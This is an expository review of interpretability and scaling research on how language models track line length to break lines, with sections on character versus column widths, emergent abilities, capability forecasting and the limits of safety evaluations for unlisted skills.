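Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test for line length in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction that shows how, on average over a thousand texts, changing the model's internal vector affects its chance of producing that token now or later. Comparing a vector with these directions gives a list of words the model is in a position to produce.

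They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped passages with three different tasks, and looked for numbers in these lists. They then exchanged the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. In their main example, the results were:

| Task | Positions with numbers in the list | Original result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Lines wrap at about the right column | Same wrap point |
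| State the character count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. The model can therefore report a line's length, but it doesn't use this reportable number to place line breaks. The number appears when it is needed to answer a question, even if the answer is only the number's first letter.

The unchanged wrap point is weaker evidence than it looks, because exchanging the number directions changes very little if they are inactive while the model continues a passage. The method also gives mostly meaningless lists in the first third of the network, and Haiku computes its character count in the first two layers, so the experiment can't show how the early count becomes a number the model can state. The "@@" experiment suggests that the early count and the stated number are connected, at least in Haiku, since the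 same marker disturbed both line breaking and an explicit comparison of lengths.

The count a model can report is also imprecise. When researchers asked a model to silently count the characters in each line, the list at the end of a 40-character line included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". In Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 percent of the top-ranked numbers matched the true line width, depending on the wording of the instruction.

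### When characters and columns differ

Even an exact character count can put text in the wrong place, because some characters take up more than one column on the screen and others take up none. The table gives typical widths in a terminal with tab stops every eight columns, although programs differ, especially for emoji:

| Text | Unicode characters | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| "tin" | 3 | 3 |
| A tab after three letters | 1 | 5 |
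| A tab after seven letters | 1 | 1 |
| Two Chinese characters | 2 | 4 |
| A thumbs-up emoji with a skin tone | 2 | 2 |
| A family emoji showing three people | 5 | 2 |

**Tabs** are the hardest case for the mechanism in Haiku, which adds up token lengths. A tab moves the text to the next tab stop, so its width depends on the column where it starts, and no single length stored in its embedding can be right everywhere. If $c$ is the current column count and the stops are eight columns apart, the count after a tab is

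$$8\left(\left\lfloor \frac{c}{8} \right\rfloor + 1\right)$$

Tabs at the start of a line are easier to track because each one takes up the full eight columns. A model could store a length of eight for the tab and handle most indented code correctly, but it would miscount tabs in the middle of a line. It would also miscount if the editor sets tab stops four columns apart, and the text doesn't normally record that setting.

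**Double-width East Asian characters** are simpler in principle. A Chinese character always takes up two columns, so a model could learn its width like any other token length. But the training data may be inconsistent, because Python's standard text-wrapping function counts a Chinese character as one unit, while a program that wraps text for a terminal may count it as two. The model would have to infer both the unit and the line width from the document.

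Emoji also complicate layout tracking because many consist of several Unicode characters displayed as one symbol, and a tokenizer may split even a single character into several tokens. The individual tokens have no width of their own, so the model has to recognise the whole group before it can count it correctly. Gurnee and colleagues defined all their quantities in characters, so their experiments don't show what Haiku does when the character count differs from the column count.

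**Box borders** make such errors easy to see. Suppose a box has room for ten columns between its vertical borders, and one row contains a space and two Chinese characters, each two columns wide. A model that counts characters will add seven spaces to make ten. The row then fills twelve columns, which pushes its right border out by two.

Models also make mistakes with borders and connecting lines in plain ASCII. Nikitin and Kravchenko list slightly misplaced dashes and vertical bars among the common errors in their test of diagram drawing, where one misplaced character can break the connection between two points. Dashes that a model adds as decoration can create a connection that shouldn't exist.

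A model's own misaligned drawing can lead it to wrong answers. Huang and colleagues asked models to sketch a described layout before answering questions about it. Only 12 to 50 percent of the sketches were accurate, and all the models without extra training answered less accurately than they did from the description alone. Adding a correct drawing to the description improved their answers, so the drawing format wasn't the problem.

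Even if a model pads a table with the correct number of spaces, the columns won't line up when an email program displays it in a **proportional font**. The tokens are the same whatever the font, so a text-only model can't detect this unless the text mentions it.

Luo and colleagues found that changing ASCII art from a fixed-width to a proportional font barely affected how well models classified it. This result is about models that read images, since a font changes how text looks but not its tokens. The researchers suggest that these models rely on something like character recognition instead of spatial arrangement.

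**Line numbers in code edits** depend on counting newlines instead of characters. The header "@@ -14,30 +31,24 @@" means the passage covers 30 lines starting at line 14 in the old file, and 24 lines starting at line 31 in the new one. A model can break lines of prose with a rough sense of position, but it has to get all four of these numbers exactly right, and an error of one in either line count can make Git reject the edit.

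The closest measurements suggest such counts are difficult for smaller models. Bassi and Tomar's probes often gave the wrong row even in tables of 15 rows or fewer, while source files can have thousands of lines. A coding tool can print the number in front of each line so that the model can copy the starting position. The model still has to count the lines in the passage unless the tool computes the header from the old and new text.

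## What this shows about predicting capabilities nobody looked for

Language models learned to break lines without anyone listing it as a skill to teach. Calling such an ability unanticipated could mean three things. It may be *unlisted*, meaning that training rewards it but nobody wrote it down in advance. It may be *abrupt*, meaning that smaller models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Or it may be *repurposed*, meaning that a circuit the model already had turns out to serve a new task. Studying the training data could reveal an unlisted ability, but it wouldn't show at what model size an abrupt one appears.

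### How well line breaking fits each meaning

Line breaking is a clear example of an unlisted ability, because training on wrapped text rewards it. But it was already known, since researchers had noticed line-length neurons in recurrent networks about ten years before Gurnee and colleagues explained the mechanism in a modern model.

The evidence that the ability appears abruptly is much weaker. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can break lines if they have enough context. The best evidence for a jump comes from T-Tech, which found a large gap between Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m but only a 2.6-point gain from Pythia-410m to a still larger Pythia model. However, T-Tech's score considers only the most likely token. If the best alternative has a probability of 0.30, raising the newline's probability from 0.29 to 0.31 turns a miss into a success, so gradual improvement can look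 like a jump. The gap between GPT-2 and Pythia also suggests that training data matters more than size.

The best candidate for a repurposed circuit is the countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B, since Dunefsky and colleagues found signs of the same circuit in many kinds of text. But they found many of these signs in the Pile, which is the kind of text that models train on. The model may therefore have been trained for all these uses from the start, rather than learning the circuit for one and reusing it for the others. A text format invented after the model was trained would be a better test.

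When "@@" appears in ordinary prose, it diverts the attention heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for counting. This failure is a clearer case of an existing mechanism operating in a new setting.

### Learning skills in order of usefulness

If training rewards an ability, the size of the reward might predict when a model will learn it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) build a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta*, and that a model either has or lacks each one. In their theory, models learn the most useful quanta first, and they learn more quanta if they are larger or trained for longer.

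The theory also assumes that usefulness follows a power law. The quantum at rank $k$ helps to predict a share of tokens

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that the loss on such a token is $b$ before the model learns the quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. The average loss falls smoothly even though each skill arrives all at once. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size of the model, so loss also falls as a power of model size, as researchers observe.

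Michaud and colleagues showed this with small networks trained on a mixture of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s at three particular places in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common puzzles, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

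They then looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model had correctly predicted with a probability of at least 0.9, and computed the gradient for each, which is how the loss on that token changes as the weights change. They assumed that predictions with similar gradients use the same part of the network, and sorted the tokens by gradient into 400 clusters. The clusters included one for continuing a numbered sequence and one for newlines in fixed-width text. Nobody had set the algorithm to look for line breaking, although a person still had to read the cluster to recognise it.

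The cluster doesn't show that line breaking is a single quantum, since line breaking combines several skills, some of which are useful elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may depend on one another, and found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for skills from a model of the data, but in its version of the theory, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which would make any one skill appear less suddenly.

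The theory suggests forecasting capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help with prediction in the training data. Line breaking would be a good test because researchers can measure how much of a text collection is wrapped. In the Pythia models, $\alpha$ is about 0.083. A skill useful half as often should therefore be about 1.9 times as far down the ranking, and a model should need about 1.9 times as many parameters to learn it.

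GPT-2 XL is worse at line breaking than the much smaller Pythia-410m. If frequency alone explained this, line breaking would have to be useful less than a quarter as often in GPT-2's training data as in Pythia's. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without GPT-2's data.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Most of the debate about unexpected capabilities has been about those that appear abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this. Wei and colleagues also wrote that people probably don't know the full range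 of tasks a model can do when prompted.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the answer counts only if all five are right. Accuracy is then about $p^5$:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
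|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 |

When a test gives no partial credit, steady progress on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by rapid success. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump disappeared. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

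*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some jumps in ability remain even when performance is scored continuously, and that they appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. The choice of scoring method therefore does not explain every jump.

Chance also plays a part. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share of successes grew gradually with size, so the jumps came largely from the usual practice of training one model per size. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, so the individual models really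 did differ.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* traces such differences to attention. For several simple tasks, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first training checkpoint where a Pythia model succeeded to the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

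### Forecasting from the loss

Forecasts of performance on particular tasks are still unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that performance followed a clean linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely alter the trend.

A model's loss is easier to predict than its capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law, as long as researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. Trying 16 combinations of settings per model size was not enough to estimate the law reliably, but trying 256 gave an accurate estimate. The paper also relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities.

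That finding helps to compare models, but it doesn't show what specific things they can do. The loss is also an average over all text, which hides small skills. By the earlier estimate, even perfect line counting would lower it by only a few thousandths of a bit per token, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that a model had learned to count.

Later training adds abilities that the pretraining loss doesn't measure. This became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that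 among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal loss, capabilities still improved about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that later training often brings out latent capabilities, which leads to large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation. Forecasters can use this effect by fine-tuning small models on a task, so that the ability appears at a smaller size than usual, and then extrapolating, as described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). However, they must already have a task in mind.

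### Forecasting from a circuit

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when a model will acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding where it occurred before and copying what came next. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token. This part of the circuit forms first, so Howe watches for it to make the prediction.

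Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Models that formed a previous-token head earlier also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head formed a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15 percent of training. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order in which the models learned induction equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, so it was detecting a change already under way.

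Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new training runs without changing it. The predicted interval contained the true time in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. Changing the learning rate or batch size could more than double the length of the warning, but the signal still came about 84 percent of the way to induction.

The rule failed in a language designed to break it. Attending to the previous token was useful there for other reasons, so the head formed even in models that could not learn induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten of those runs. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of the behaviour.

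The early sign of line breaking could be the curve for character counts, which Chaudhari watched form in a small model. But researchers know to look for that curve only because others have already worked out the circuit. Howe likewise limits the claim to small models and to named capabilities with known precursors.

### How researchers found the line-breaking circuit

Gurnee and colleagues made their unsuccessful start with probes and patching partly to see whether they could manage without sparse features. They made three mistakes:

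| What they did at first | What they later found |
|---|---|
| Did not separate line width from character count | Haiku represents the two as distinct quantities |
| Did not expect line width to be only at newlines | Ordinary words do not carry it |
| Trained one-dimensional regression probes | The count lies on a curve in several dimensions |

These mistakes could easily have led to a false negative. A probe for line width at ordinary words would have found little, and the researchers might have concluded that Haiku doesn't represent the width at all.

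The researchers learned what to measure from the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, which had separate features for each quantity and showed which tokens each feature was active on. Tests on text with known line widths then made the features' roles clear, so the researchers could go back to probes to map the curves.

The researchers think they probably could not have reached this understanding without the features. This is one team's experience, not a controlled comparison, but the account is believable because it describes specific errors that the features corrected.

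The researchers had already chosen to study line breaking, so the features led them to the variables behind it but not to the ability itself. They could also check their guesses easily, because a short program can wrap text at any width. There is no equivalent check for a quantity such as how much a writer trusts a source. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that better automatic labels would help most in areas that are harder to verify, but T-Tech found that such labels are already weak for position features.

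### Finding curves without naming the variable

Most methods for studying a curve inside a model need someone to name the quantity it represents first. Bhalla and colleagues describe a method that starts from the sparse features alone and looks for groups that seem to belong together.

They record only whether each feature is active, with $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't. They then fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

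$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other.

A strong coupling between two features, positive or negative, suggests that they belong to the same curve. In Haiku's character count, for example, neighbouring features are often active together. Features for the start and end of a long line are never active on the same token, although they describe the same quantity.

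The method recovered the known groups in artificial data built from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, it found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, which the researchers already knew about. It also found one they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. An earlier approach that groups features by the similarity of their directions did not separate the known curves, because features for different parts of the same curve can point in very different directions.

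Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct. They compared it with other ways of grouping features on only three known curves, with three features from each. A person still has to work out what each new group means.

The published examples do not include character counts, and layer 19 is well past layer 5, where Llama's count is easiest to read. Running the method at layer 5 would be a good test, because T-Tech has already listed features there that track position. If the method grouped these features together, it could have revealed Gurnee and colleagues' main variable without anyone asking about line length.

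### What evaluations of named skills can miss

Safety evaluations usually test for abilities that someone has thought of. If models also have others, a model could do well on every test and still have a dangerous ability. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a related worry, that larger models could one day acquire dangerous capabilities without warning, though they doubt that most reported jumps in ability are real. Line breaking is better evidence for the worry about overlooked abilities than for the one about sudden jumps.

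Line breaking is poor evidence that abilities appear from nowhere, because it follows from the training objective. A model can't predict wrapped text well without keeping count of line length. But to predict the ability in advance, someone has to notice the pattern in the data, and large text collections contain a vast number of patterns. Knowing the training objective also isn't enough to predict which models will succeed, and GPT-2 mostly fails.

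If the objection is right, evaluators should test the finished model and also examine the training data for skills that would help a model predict the next token. For reinforcement learning, they would have to examine the tasks and graders that determine the rewards.

Researchers explained line breaking only after they knew models could do it, but Gurnee and colleagues then used their explanation to predict the further boundary heads and the effect of "@@" in prose, which few people would have thought to test. Understanding a circuit can therefore help researchers find unexpected behaviour close to a known skill, but nobody has shown that it can help them find a dangerous skill that no one suspected.

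The hardest objection to answer is that one harmless skill is weak evidence about dangerous ones. Models get a lot of practice at breaking lines, and researchers can check the results automatically. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task the model does well because they expected it to have a clearer mechanism. A dangerous skill might be rare in the training text, involve many steps, or depend on later training and access to tools. Line breaking gives no basis for estimating how likely a model is to have such a skill.

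The ability to track line length is a counterexample to the assumption that a model lacks an ability because nobody listed it. Finding out how common unlisted abilities are would take a broad sample. Researchers could cluster a large model's predictions, as Michaud and colleagues did for the smallest Pythia model, and count how many clusters match a skill in an existing evaluation. Their method currently takes too much computation to use on large models. It would also sample ordinary text, where dangerous skills rarely help with prediction, so most of the unlisted abilities it found would probably be harmless.
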